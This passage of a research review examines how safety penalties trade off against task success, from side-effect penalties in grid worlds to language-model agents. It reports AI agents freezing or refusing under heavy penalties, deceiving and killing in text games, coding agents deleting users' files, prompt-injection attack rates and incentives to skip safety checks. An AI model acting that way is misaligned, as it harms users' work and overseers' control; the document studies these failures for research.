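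The agents responded by attacking the yellow patterns. At a weight of 0.5 in the removal task, damage to those patterns rose from 0.09, about the level expected by chance, to 0.91. The average run lengthened from 131 steps to 988, apparently because the agents stayed to clear new growth. The score of 7 leaves out this damage, so it overstates how well the agents did.

Navigation had the worst results in the 2019 experiments. Agents reached the exit in 64% of runs without a penalty, 6.7% with a penalty weight of 0.1, and 3.4% with a weight of 0.2. Damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 without a penalty to 0.65 and 0.75 at those weights, but it varied so much between runs that the increase may be due to chance. The agents had no memory and easily got caught in loops behind walls, so they struggled with this task even before the penalty made it harder.

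### Penalising side effects that nobody listed

Counting changed squares is a crude measure of harm. It treats a box that the agent has moved aside like one it has wedged in a corner for good. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed measuring the options an agent has destroyed. At each step the agent receives

r(s, a) − λ d(s; s′)

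where s is the current state, s′ is a baseline state to compare it with, and d is the relative reachability penalty:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| states x. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to x. It is the highest expected discounted reward the agent can get for reaching x from s, where the reward for arriving after N steps is γᵣᴺ. When γᵣ = 1, R(s; x) is the highest probability with which the agent can ever reach x.

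Suppose a storeroom has one vase and 20 squares where the robot can stand. There are 40 states, 20 with the vase intact and 20 with it broken. Breaking the vase makes the 20 intact states permanently unreachable, so d is 0.5. With two vases there are 80 states, and d is 0.5 if the robot breaks one and 0.75 if it breaks both. Earlier methods checked only whether the robot could return to the baseline state, so the penalty was 1 in either case, and a robot that had broken one vase had no reason to spare the second.

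Averaging over states only partly solves this problem. With ten vases, breaking the first still adds a penalty of 0.5, and breaking the other nine adds slightly less than 0.5 in total. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people value most, which could correct this but would require some of the human judgement that the method was meant to avoid.

The baseline matters as much as the measure, and each of the obvious choices caused trouble in their small test worlds:

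- Starting state: A conveyor belt carries sushi to a customer. The agent took the sushi off the belt, because the customer's meal would have been an irreversible change.
- Doing nothing from the start: The agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. It collected the reward and put the vase back, because the vase would have broken without it.
- Doing nothing for one step: The agent compares each action with a pause at that moment. This avoided both failures, provided the agent also simulated what would happen later.

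Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a gap in the third option. In their example, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the draught will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent is penalised when it opens the door, but after that the vase would break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. They recommend comparing with inaction from the start of the run and rewarding the agent for future tasks that inaction would have left possible.

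### The vase and the omelette

Two examples from the 2018 paper show that the penalty weight has to separate avoidable irreversible changes from necessary ones. In the first, a robot must get from one place to another quickly, but taking the shortest path would break a vase. In the second, a robot must break eggs to make an omelette. A constraint against any irreversible change would forbid the omelette, however much the owner wanted it.

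A penalty can allow the omelette and still protect the vase if

(reward saved by the shortcut) / d(vase) < λ < (reward for the omelette) / d(eggs).

Suppose d is 0.5 for both changes, the detour around the vase takes 2 extra steps that each reduce the reward by 1, and making the omelette earns a reward of 50. With any λ between 4 and 100, the agent goes around the vase and still makes the omelette. But if the detour takes 60 extra steps, the agent only avoids the vase when λ is above 120, and only makes the omelette when λ is below 100. No single weight produces both behaviours, so the designer needs to change the rewards or measure the two kinds of damage differently.

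Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights from 0.1 to 300 for each penalty and kept the one with the best average on a hidden performance score. Their results therefore show each method at its best. A designer without such a score would need another way to find the right range. In the 2020 paper they chose the highest weight that still let the agent finish its task. If the trade-off is as abrupt as in SafeLife's removal task, this rule would set the weight just below the point where task performance collapses and would add little safety.

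### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with goals that the agent could pursue. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent several auxiliary reward functions besides its task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best return it could get on the i-th of these after taking action a in state s, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises

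R(s, a) − λ × Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅).

The penalty applies to any action that changes how well the agent could achieve these other goals, even if the change is an improvement. It deliberately includes improvements because a penalty on losses alone would let the agent disable its own off-switch, which keeps more options open. The auxiliary rewards that define these goals can be random. Five were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner, presumably because a stuck crate interferes with many goals at once.

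In these small worlds, the formula determined the λ above which the agent stopped completing its task. Reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the run, which reduced every auxiliary value to zero. This made the penalty fraction exactly 1, so finishing was worth 1 − λ. At any λ above 1, the agent never finished, even though finishing did no damage. When λ was too low, it took the short path and wedged the crate. The upper limit of the usable range therefore depended on how the designers scaled the penalty and ended the runs.

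Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied the method to SafeLife. Their single auxiliary reward came from a network trained to compress the agent's view of the grid into one number. Training took five million steps on most tasks. The agent explored at random for the first 100,000 steps and learned the auxiliary values over the next million. Over the remaining steps, λ rose steadily from 0.001 to 0.1. This version of the formula leaves out the scaling, so these values of λ can't be compared with those from 2019.

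The table compares the result with the same learning algorithm trained without a penalty.

| SafeLife task | Reward | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Creation, few green patterns | Higher | 28% of the level without a penalty |
| Creation, more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Creation, with generators | 111% of the level without a penalty | 39% |
| Removal, no generators | About the same | About 75% |

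Agents trained with the simple penalty on changed squares had usually earned nothing in the creation task with generators. In the same task, agents trained with the alternative penalty earned more reward than those without a penalty, did less than half the damage and finished sooner. In the removal task and the harder static creation task, the simple penalty reduced side effects more than the alternative did, but it also reduced reward more. The larger drop in side effects is unsurprising, since the agent causes almost every change in a static level.

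Wainwright and Eckersley found that their penalty almost always reduced performance, and concluded that performance trades off against safety. Turner and colleagues reply that this may be true of optimal policies but not of the policies agents actually learn. Their own result supports this, because no penalty can raise the best task reward available. If a penalised agent earns 111% of what an unpenalised agent earns, the unpenalised agent must have fallen short of the optimum. They suspect the penalty also acted as a hint that sped up learning.

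Raising λ further soon cancelled the benefit. Turner and colleagues tried final weights of 0.1, 0.5, 1 and 5 in the easiest creation task. The agent grew more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving at 1 and 5. The results also depended on the levels used. At the default weight of 0.1, the agent in this sweep caused just over half as many side effects as ordinary training, compared with 28% as many in the main experiment on the same task. In the main experiment, each agent was trained and tested on the same eight levels. Side effects tended to increase when agents trained on more levels, although they remained below those of ordinary training. Turner and colleagues did not test navigation.

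### Points and harmful acts in text games

Text games offer a wider choice of misdeeds. MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Alexander Pan and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 134 games with more than 572,000 scenes. In each scene the agent picks from a list of actions, and labels record the points at stake and whether an action involves deception, theft, killing or other harm. Pan and colleagues trained one agent for points alone and another with an "artificial conscience", which lowers the value of any action that a classifier judges harmful:

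Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − λ if the harm score is above a threshold, and Q(s, a) otherwise.

Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Machiavellian Agents*, repeated the comparison on ten of the games and added a method that needs no retraining. They take the agent trained for points and mix its action probabilities with those of a classifier trained to recognise one kind of harm:

π(a) = (1 − α) P_points(a) + α P_classifier(a)

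Each agent played every game ten times. Points are a percentage of the total available. An agent that acts at random scores 100 on violations and power-seeking.

| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for points | 29.7 | 162 | 164 |
| Trained with harm penalty | 27.7 | 106 | 106 |
| Mixed, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100 | 96 |
| Classifier only, α = 1 | 11.9 | 95 | 88 |
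| True labels instead of a classifier | 13.1 | 82 | 89 |

The training penalty reduced violations by about a third and points by only 7%, so most of the extra harm that came from pursuing points was unnecessary for earning them. Compared with the penalised agent, the agent with α = 0.5 committed about 5% fewer violations but earned 44% fewer points. Mujtaba and colleagues say their approach reduces unethical behaviour more than the training penalty does. The averages support this, but an owner who also cares about points might well prefer the penalty.

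These averages understate how much the method can reduce a single kind of harm, because each mixed agent avoids only one kind. When the harm to avoid was killing, the agent with α = 1 killed half as often as the penalised agent. But agents that killed less often tended to deceive and spy more, probably because the games offer lying as an alternative to murder. If a designer penalises only some harms, the agent may turn to others.

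The last two rows also point to a limit in the classifier, because an agent using the true labels earned more points and committed fewer violations than the classifier-only agent. The classifiers were right about 89% of the time, and their mistakes may account for part of the apparent conflict between points and good conduct. Mujtaba and colleagues varied α but used a single setting of the training penalty, so their curves don't show how performance would change as that penalty rises.

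### Energy use in a laboratory machine

In an industrial control experiment from May 2025, researchers penalised energy use instead of damage. They trained agents in simulation to hold the Quanser Aero 2, a bench-top machine with two rotors, at a chosen angle. The reward at each step was

Rₜ = −(1 − α)|Δₜ| − αPₜ

where Δₜ is the deviation from the target angle, Pₜ is the electrical power, both on normalised scales, and α is the weight on energy. They began with α at 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Behaviour differed so much between the first two that they added 0.05 and 0.10. Each setting had five training runs of 500,000 steps, and one agent per setting then controlled the real machine without further training.

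Agents trained with α up to 0.25 drove the motors hard, overshot the target and kept oscillating, both in simulation and on the machine. Their results were dominated, although a designer would expect a low α to give accurate control with high power use. Agents trained with larger α moved more smoothly, and their results lay on the measured Pareto front.

The dominated results at 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25 point to a failure of learning, leaving aside small differences between discounted training returns and the averages in the plot. Perfect training would have found the policy with the best weighted sum, and when both weights are positive, no other policy can dominate that one. In preliminary tests, the problem was milder when the researchers replaced Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each parameter, with plain gradient descent. The energy penalty seems to have steadied the training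 as well as saving power. These were early results, with only one agent per setting on the real machine, but they suggest that the plot is not a reliable guide to the exchange rate between accuracy and energy.

### Agents that give up before they have learned

Standing still can be the right response to a large penalty if every way of doing the task causes harm. But an agent may also stop because its early attempts were clumsy. Suppose the storeroom robot earns 20 for arriving and loses 1 per step, with a limit of 20 steps and λ = 1.2. The middle route is then worth 20 − 10 − 4.8 = 5.2. An untrained robot might do 30 units of harm per run and arrive one time in ten. If it uses all 20 steps, it averages 2 − 20 − 36 = −54, while standing still scores −20. Learning therefore pushes it towards standing still, and once it stops moving it will never find the middle route.

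With these numbers, wandering beats standing still only when λ is below about 0.067. A designer could start with λ below that value and increase it as the robot becomes less clumsy. Turner and colleagues raised their SafeLife penalty gradually for this reason, and warn that an agent facing too large a penalty will choose inaction before it has time to adapt. Wainwright and Eckersley also phased in their penalty, but many of their agents still stopped completing the task.

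*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that gave up in this way. It had to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water, which brought a penalty and ended the run. The island had four layouts, and the agent saw an image of the whole grid. After some early falls, it came to value every square as if it were dangerous and spent its runs moving back and forth between two or three squares near the start. A second agent, which was also given the distance from its current square to the nearest water, learned to reach the goal. The island, the reward and the penalty were the same for both agents, so the first agent's failure was not evidence that safety and the task conflicted.

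Designers rarely have such a distance available, so Mani and colleagues also trained a network on all of the agent's experience to predict how many steps separate each state from the next failure. Adding this prediction to the agent's input made the agent safer during training and helped it learn faster in simulated driving, navigation and hand-control tasks.

A better starting point for training can help an agent complete its task despite a high penalty. *Trajectory First* (2025) tested this with a robot arm that had to press a button, under a collision penalty deliberately set far too high. Agents trained with an existing method, Domino, avoided all contact, including with the button, and scored close to zero. The paper's own method first finds movements that already earn a high reward, then starts training from them. Its return also fell under the high penalty, but every policy it learned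 pressed the button. A designer who saw only Domino's scores might have concluded that the task was impossible at that level of safety.

Changing the learning rule can also shift the whole measured trade-off between return and harm. Mani and colleagues varied the starting value of λ in a PID Lagrangian method and compared agents with and without their pessimistic updates. At every starting value, the updates gave a better trade-off. A plot made without them would have overstated throughout how much return an agent must give up to reduce harm.

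Recent benchmarks make such errors easier to detect. In *HASARD*, Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) built six tasks in the video game Doom, where the agent sees only a first-person image. In one it must descend a cave quickly without being hurt by long falls, and in another it must collect weapons without overloading itself. They designed every task so that an agent can avoid harm, although a greedy strategy may earn reward faster. On these tasks, *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports agents that, in several settings, earned a higher average reward than the human baseline and did less harm, so the human results in those settings were not on the true Pareto front either.

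Yu and colleagues' method targets sudden changes in the penalty. In the ordinary Lagrangian, the best-response penalty weight for a fixed policy jumps from zero to the largest allowed value as harm crosses the limit. They change the objective so that this weight can lie between the two extremes. Average harm stayed within the limit in all six settings they tested.

Fixed weights are still hard to set. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight, from 0.3 to 1,000, on agents that adapt to a new task from a record of their recent runs. The aim was to find the weight with the fewest violations among those that did not clearly lower the return. That weight was 1 for a simple point robot that had to reach a goal past hazards, and 0.3, the smallest tested, in a grid task called DarkRoom. For a simulated car that had to reach a goal, no tested weight qualified.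 A weight below 0.3 might have qualified, or one of the tested weights might have done so with a better-trained agent.

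## Do language-model agents trade task completion against safety?

Language-model agents trade task completion against safety in most measured results, but several experiments suggest that training methods cause much of the conflict, and that many tasks allow behaviour that is both safe and helpful. A language model becomes an agent when a developer lets it use software tools, such as a file system, an email account or a web browser. It can then do harm directly, whereas a chatbot's answer does harm only if somebody acts on it.

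### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Developers shape much of a model's behaviour with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If people give one overall verdict on each pair, they have to weigh helpfulness against harm themselves, and the developer can't adjust that balance afterwards.

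In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had crowdworkers rank answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and mark each answer as safe or unsafe after checking it against 14 kinds of harm. The crowdworkers agreed with one another on 69% of the helpfulness rankings and 67% of the safety judgements, compared with 62% when they gave answers from the first training round a single overall ranking. The researchers then trained a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm, where a positive C means the answer is harmful. They trained the language model to maximise average R while keeping average C within a limit, using the Lagrangian method to adjust the penalty weight λ.

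Dai and colleagues would have preferred to limit the harm score of every answer, but found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning. If only the average score must stay at or below zero, five harmless answers that score −1 each can offset one harmful answer that scores +5.

"Safe RLHF" trained Alpaca-7B, a small language model, in three rounds. Human reviewers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. The reviewers also found the final model more helpful, so the original was far from the Pareto front.

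The same team trained models with seven fixed values of λ, from 0.01 to 100. Values of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one objective at the expense of the other, and values of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than the Lagrangian method. With perfect training, a fixed λ equal to the Lagrangian method's final λ should do equally well, so the method's advantage must come from its search. Either the best λ lay between the values tested, or changing λ during training helped the model learn.

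Later researchers changed the limit or applied it at a different stage. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) reports that one successor replaces the limit that applies on average with a high-confidence guarantee. The paper's own method leaves the trained model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model writes its answer. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty.

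### Multiplying the scores

OpenAI has multiplied the two scores. Its earlier models learned either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show the weakness of the earlier approach with two prompts about igniting fireworks material. Both prompts ask for the same technical details, but o3 fully answered one and refused the more suspicious-sounding one.

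Their alternative, safe-completion training, judges the answer and not the request. Each answer receives a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

r = h × s.

A severe violation of OpenAI's content policy gets s = 0, and a borderline one gets an intermediate value. The helpfulness score also includes credit for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safer alternative.

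A product can select compromises that a weighted sum misses. Suppose a model can answer an ambiguous question in three ways:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| General explanation with some risky detail | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Refusal with a brief reason | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The general explanation has the highest product. No weighted sum ranks it first, because it scores higher than the full instructions only if the weight on helpfulness is below 0.545, and higher than the refusal only if that weight is above 0.571.

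Yuan and colleagues describe their aim as maximising helpfulness while strictly respecting the safety policy, but multiplying helpfulness (h) by safety (s) is less strict. An answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 earns 0.63, more than a fully compliant answer with h = 0.6. Only a safety score of 0 removes the reward however helpful the answer is. But the reward applies to each answer separately, so a very safe answer to one prompt can't offset a harmful answer to another.

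To test the method, the team trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They graded four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. Compared with refusal training, safe-completion training produced safer answers to ambiguous prompts and about equally safe answers to clearly benign or malicious ones. Among safe answers, helpfulness rose slightly on benign and ambiguous prompts and by more than one point, on a scale from 1 to 4, on malicious ones. Safety fell slightly in one category, malicious prompts about illicit activity.

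The large gain on malicious prompts mostly reflects better refusals. On the grading scale, a bare refusal scores 1, general safety advice 2, and concrete safe alternatives 3, so a model can gain two points without doing more of what the user asked. Human reviewers, who applied their own standards to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, also preferred the new method. They rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for refusal training, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons, against 30% for refusal training. GPT-5 beat o3 by similar margins, although those models differ in much more than safety training.

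### Plaut's experiments with simulated tools

An agent with tools can do damage while carrying out a legitimate request, such as "delete some files to free up space", so it can't stay safe just by declining harmful requests, as a chatbot often can. Plaut studied this problem with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. In each task, one language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools, and a third scores the run from 0 to 3 for both safety and helpfulness. The scores below are typical.

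| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the task | 3 | 0 |
| Completes it directly but unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |
| Points out missing information and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |

In one task, the user says that a patient needs a larger dose of a diabetes drug but doesn't say how much. Before safety training, Qwen 2.5 7B guessed a dose and overwrote an existing order, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked the user for the dose, scoring 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

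Plaut collected 3,888 runs, one for each task from each of 27 models, and paired runs whose scores differed by at least 2 points. He used these pairs to train four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Mistral NeMo and Phi 4. The training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the better run in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without a separate reward model or new trial and error. He used half the tasks for training and half for testing, and repeated the experiment with three random splits. Two different models scored the runs, and each trained model was tested with the scorer that had not scored its training data.

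He had expected the original models to be safe and helpfulness training to undo this. But the original models already scored poorly on safety, because they tended to act at the first opportunity. He therefore trained them for safety first and for helpfulness second, and measured how much of the safety gain survived:

persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

S_both is the safety score after both rounds of training, S_safe is the score after safety training alone, and S_help is the score after helpfulness training alone. For example, if S_safe were 2.4 and S_help were 1.4, an S_both of 2.24 would mean a persistence of 84%.

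An average of 84% of the safety gain persisted after helpfulness training at both training strengths Plaut tried, though individual models ranged from 64% to 105%. When he reversed the order, an average of only 11% of the helpfulness gain persisted after safety training at one strength and 4% at the other. Plaut doubts that his helpfulness training was too weak to change much, but he has not ruled it out.

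In a plot of each trained model's change in helpfulness against its change in safety, the points fell close to one declining line, which accounted for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both scores at once only produced another point on that line.

The tasks don't seem to force this trade-off. Safety and helpfulness were almost unrelated across the individual runs used for training (R² = 0.01). Qwen 3 32B gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a score of 2.60 for helpfulness and 2.51 for safety, while Phi 4, before Plaut's training, scored 2.69 and 1.74. GPT-5.1 was much safer and nearly as helpful, which suggests that most of the apparent conflict wasn't real.

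Joint training's weak results may be partly due to how Plaut chose his pairs. He averaged the two scores and kept a pair only if the averages differed by at least 2. The best behaviour in the table averages 3, a refusal averages 1.5, and an unsafe completion averages between 1.5 and 2. These gaps are all smaller than 2, so the joint data would seldom have paired the best behaviour with a refusal or an unsafe completion, the alternatives that one-sided models fall into. It would mostly have been paired with runs that averaged 1 or less, such as failed attempts that were also unsafe. Plaut notes that joint training also had far fewer pairs than the other kinds, and suggests this as a possible cause.

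He also acknowledges that the study covers only one training method, one set of tasks and four small models that are far from the state of the art, and that it doesn't explain why safety persisted. Reinforcement learning might find the better behaviour where DPO on a fixed set of runs does not. Larger models might also learn it more easily from the same pairs.

### Safer behaviour without training

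*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reduced unsafe behaviour on ToolEmu without changing the model. The system prompts the model to list three to five safety rules for the task before it starts. It then generates several candidate actions, combines the good ones, rewrites the poor ones and uses GPT-4o to choose among the results. If every candidate breaks the rules, the system stops.

With GPT-4 as the agent, the new system reduced unsafe behaviour from 22.22% of runs to 6.99%, while helpfulness, measured on a different scale from Plaut's, fell from 7.57 to 7.28. An older defence, in which the model checks its own output for harm, also reduced unsafe behaviour to 6.99% but lowered helpfulness to 4.17. Anyone who had tested only the older defence would have greatly overestimated how much helpfulness an agent must lose to become safer. With Qwen 2.5 72B, the new system reduced unsafe behaviour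 from 21.53% to 4.17% and raised helpfulness from 6.69 to 7.06.

With GPT-3.5, a simple instruction to put safety first did better than the new system, matching its rate of unsafe behaviour and scoring 8.41 for helpfulness against the system's 6.24. The exact rates are uncertain, because the paper gives the system's GPT-3.5 rate as 6.99% in one table and 2.08% in another. The helpfulness scores may also overstate how much of the task the system completed. Plaut found that ToolEmu's original scoring instructions essentially measure whether the agent completed the task safely, so he removed the references to safety. If Wan and colleagues kept the original wording, a safer agent would score as more helpful even if it did no more of the task.

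### Why safety may not carry over to new tasks

An agent can learn to be safe and helpful on its training tasks and still be unsafe on others. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this problem is partly inherent to safety, because a small change in a task can greatly change the safe way to do it.

In the storeroom, for example, moving the goal by one square hardly changes the shortest path, but the best path that avoids every crate may switch to the other side of a stack. A robot that has learned paths to some goals can therefore guess the shortest path to a new goal more easily than the safe one.

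Slutzky and colleagues prove a version of this for linear control, where the next state is a fixed multiple of the present state, plus the effect of the action, plus a disturbance. The task specifies how costly it is to be in each state. The ordinary controller minimises average cost, and the safe controller minimises cost under the worst disturbances of a limited total size. They compare the Lipschitz constants of the two, which measure the largest change in the controller per unit of change in the task:

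Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖)) × Lip(ordinary)

‖A‖ measures how much of the present state carries over to the next step, ‖B‖ measures how strongly actions affect the state, and ‖R⁻¹‖ measures how lightly actions are penalized. The factor α lies between 0 and 1 and depends on how well these properties align.

The theorem doesn't always support the paper's conclusion. With a single state variable and B = R = 1, α is 1 and the multiplier is 1/(6A). At A = 0.1 the multiplier is about 1.7, so the safe controller is more sensitive to the task. At A = 0.25, just under the limit of about 0.26 that the proof requires in this case, it is about 0.67, which leaves open whether the safe controller is more sensitive. The multiplier is largest when A is close to zero, but there the state fades almost completely on its own and the ordinary controller has little to do in any task. In numerical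 tests, however, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, even where the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

They then trained agents to imitate either a teacher that followed safety rules or one that ignored them. The table shows how far the agents' actions were from the teacher's. These errors can be compared only within the same setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
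|---|---|---|---|
| Linear control | Safe | 2.2 | 4,018 |
| | Ignores safety | 1.4 | 34 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.6 | 145 |
| | Withstands disturbances | 0.7 | 194 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.3 | 25 |
| Language-model agent | Safe | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The language-model agent, a Llama model with one billion parameters, learned from GPT-5.2 to handle customer records in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher notified users before saving personal information and warned them about invalid email addresses. On new kinds of tasks, the error rose by 57% for the agent with the safe teacher and by 7% for the other agent.

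A larger imitation error doesn't necessarily mean more harm, since an agent may depart from its teacher by being too cautious. Slutzky and colleagues chose to measure imitation error because safety rules change how much reward is attainable, which would make rewards hard to compare. Their experiments cover only agents that learn by imitation, and the language model was very small. Still, the results are a reason to measure safety and task success on tasks the agent has not seen. An agent that scores well on both in familiar tasks might keep its skill in new ones but lose some of its caution.

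### Training coding agents to leave users' work alone

The clearest practical case of this trade-off is a coding agent that deletes or overwrites a user's work to finish its own task. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered edits a user had made during the task. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI added a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. An agent could also earn this reward by abandoning the task, so the reward makes sense only alongside one for completing it.

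OpenAI also built a test of whether a model preserves users' changes and avoids destructive actions, and ran it again for its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). *The Agentic Blast Radius* (2026) reports, citing OpenAI's card for the next model, that GPT-5.6 Sol behaved destructively in 0.019% of cases in an internal simulation, compared with 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The card attributed this partly to overeagerness, since the model tended to assume it could do anything the user had not clearly forbidden.

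After its release, GPT-5.6 deleted users' files in a handful of cases, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*. The users had given the model full access to their computers, without the sandbox that normally confines it. The model tried to redirect a variable that points to the user's home directory and deleted the directory by mistake. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the next major model as significantly less likely to take potentially destructive actions.

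Rates this low are hard to reduce through training if the reward depends on averages. Suppose the 0.019% rate applied to each task and a deletion destroyed 40 hours of the user's work. The expected loss would be about 27 seconds per task. If asking for confirmation prevented every deletion but delayed the user by 30 seconds per task, a reward based on average time would favour not asking, even though many users would prefer to be asked.

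*Claude Code*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes a test of destructive behaviour in situations where it was much more likely. The testers took internal coding sessions in which a model had done something destructive, cut them off just before that point, and let two models continue. In sessions that came from Claude Opus 4.6, Opus acted destructively again about 40% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so about 15% of the time. This comparison put Opus at a disadvantage because the testers had picked the sessions for its mistakes, but Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus in sessions picked for its own mistakes.

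These comparisons between successive models can't show how much the safety training reduced task success, because newer models are also more capable. To measure that, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the simulated user, then compare how much damage each version did and how many tasks it completed.

### A risk budget for each run

A developer can also limit an agent's risk while it works. Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, give the agent a budget for each run, and every action uses up some of it. Before a step, their system does the following:

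1. Generate 200 possible outcomes of the proposed action and assign each a risk cost.
2. Take the costliest 5% and average them, with the most weight on the worst.
3. Allow the action if this average fits within what is left of the budget. Otherwise reject it and try another, and stop the run if several retries fail.

Each action's penalty comes from fixed rules and a language model's assessment of the context. By the rules alone, a routine search has a penalty of 0.4, and an irreversible action in the second-highest risk class has a penalty of 13.2. A budget of 20 would allow one such irreversible action but not two. Fifty routine searches would also use it up, so a long, harmless task could leave too little for a risky step the user needs.

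Most of the tests concern prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions for the agent. Direct attacks place the instructions in the user's prompt, and indirect attacks place them in material that a tool returns. The table gives averages for four models, from Llama 3 70B to GPT-5.2.

| | No defence | Budget of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeed | 76.9% | 45.2% |
| Indirect attacks that succeed | 48.6% | 29.7% |
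| Tasks completed when there is no attack | 61.8% | 63.6% |

Pan and colleagues also varied the budget from 5 to 10,000 under direct attack. On all four models, a larger budget let the agent complete more tasks but also let more attacks through. Small budgets blocked harmless steps as well as risky ones. Pan and colleagues recommend a budget of about 20, but they chose it from these same tests, so other tasks might need a different budget.

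At that setting, the table shows slightly higher task completion than for an undefended agent. A limit on its own can only remove options, so the small gain may be noise or the result of the extra attempts that the system makes when it rejects a step. The trade-off therefore appears mainly when the budget is tighter than it needs to be, or so loose that it lets attacks through. Even at 20, nearly half of the direct attacks still succeeded.

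Measuring the average outcome instead of the worst 5% raised the success rate of direct attacks on GPT-5.2 from 48.4% to 77.8%. The agent also completed slightly fewer ordinary tasks.

### The price of thinking longer

For a language model, the counterpart of time and energy is the amount of text it generates, counted in tokens (words or parts of words). Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes them more accurate but slower and more expensive. A developer can discourage long reasoning in the same way as harm, by giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracting λ for every thousand tokens.

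Suppose a model can reason for 500 or 4,500 tokens. On hard questions the longer reasoning raises its accuracy from 50% to 80%, and on easy ones from 95% to 97%. The extra 4,000 tokens are worthwhile on hard questions if λ is below 0.075, and on easy ones only if λ is below 0.005. With equal numbers of each, the penalty has these effects:

| Penalty per thousand tokens | Reasoning | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
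|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always long | 88.5% | 4,500 |
| 0.02 | Long on hard questions only | 87.5% | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | Always short | 72.5% | 500 |

A moderate penalty cuts token use by 44% and lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A penalty five times as large lowers accuracy by another 15 points. The model can achieve the moderate trade-off only if it can recognise which questions are hard.

Subtracting a length penalty also rewards the model for giving up. On a question it can't answer, the shortest wrong answer scores highest. If the developer instead multiplies the reward for a correct answer by a factor that shrinks with length, all wrong answers score 0. The model then gains nothing by giving up early, but it also has less reason to stop when further reasoning is useless.

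Safety checks also use tokens and computing time. Pan and colleagues' system took 2.34 times as long to run as an undefended agent, mostly because it had to generate outcomes. Generating fewer outcomes would have saved time but let more attacks through. On GPT-4o, direct attacks succeeded 40.4% of the time with 200 outcomes per step, 55.2% with 100 and 68.5% with one.

A length penalty could make an agent less safe, even if the developer meant only to save money, because safety checks can take extra tokens. Yuan and colleagues train OpenAI's models to reason about the safety policy before they answer, and the best behaviour in Plaut's tasks involves looking things up before acting. Suppose a check takes 300 tokens and prevents one harmful action in every thousand tasks. With a length penalty of λ = 0.02 per thousand tokens, the check adds 0.006 to the penalty on each task. The agent will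 learn to skip it unless the penalty for the harmful action is more than 6, or six times the reward for a correct answer.

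## How should the weights or limits be chosen?

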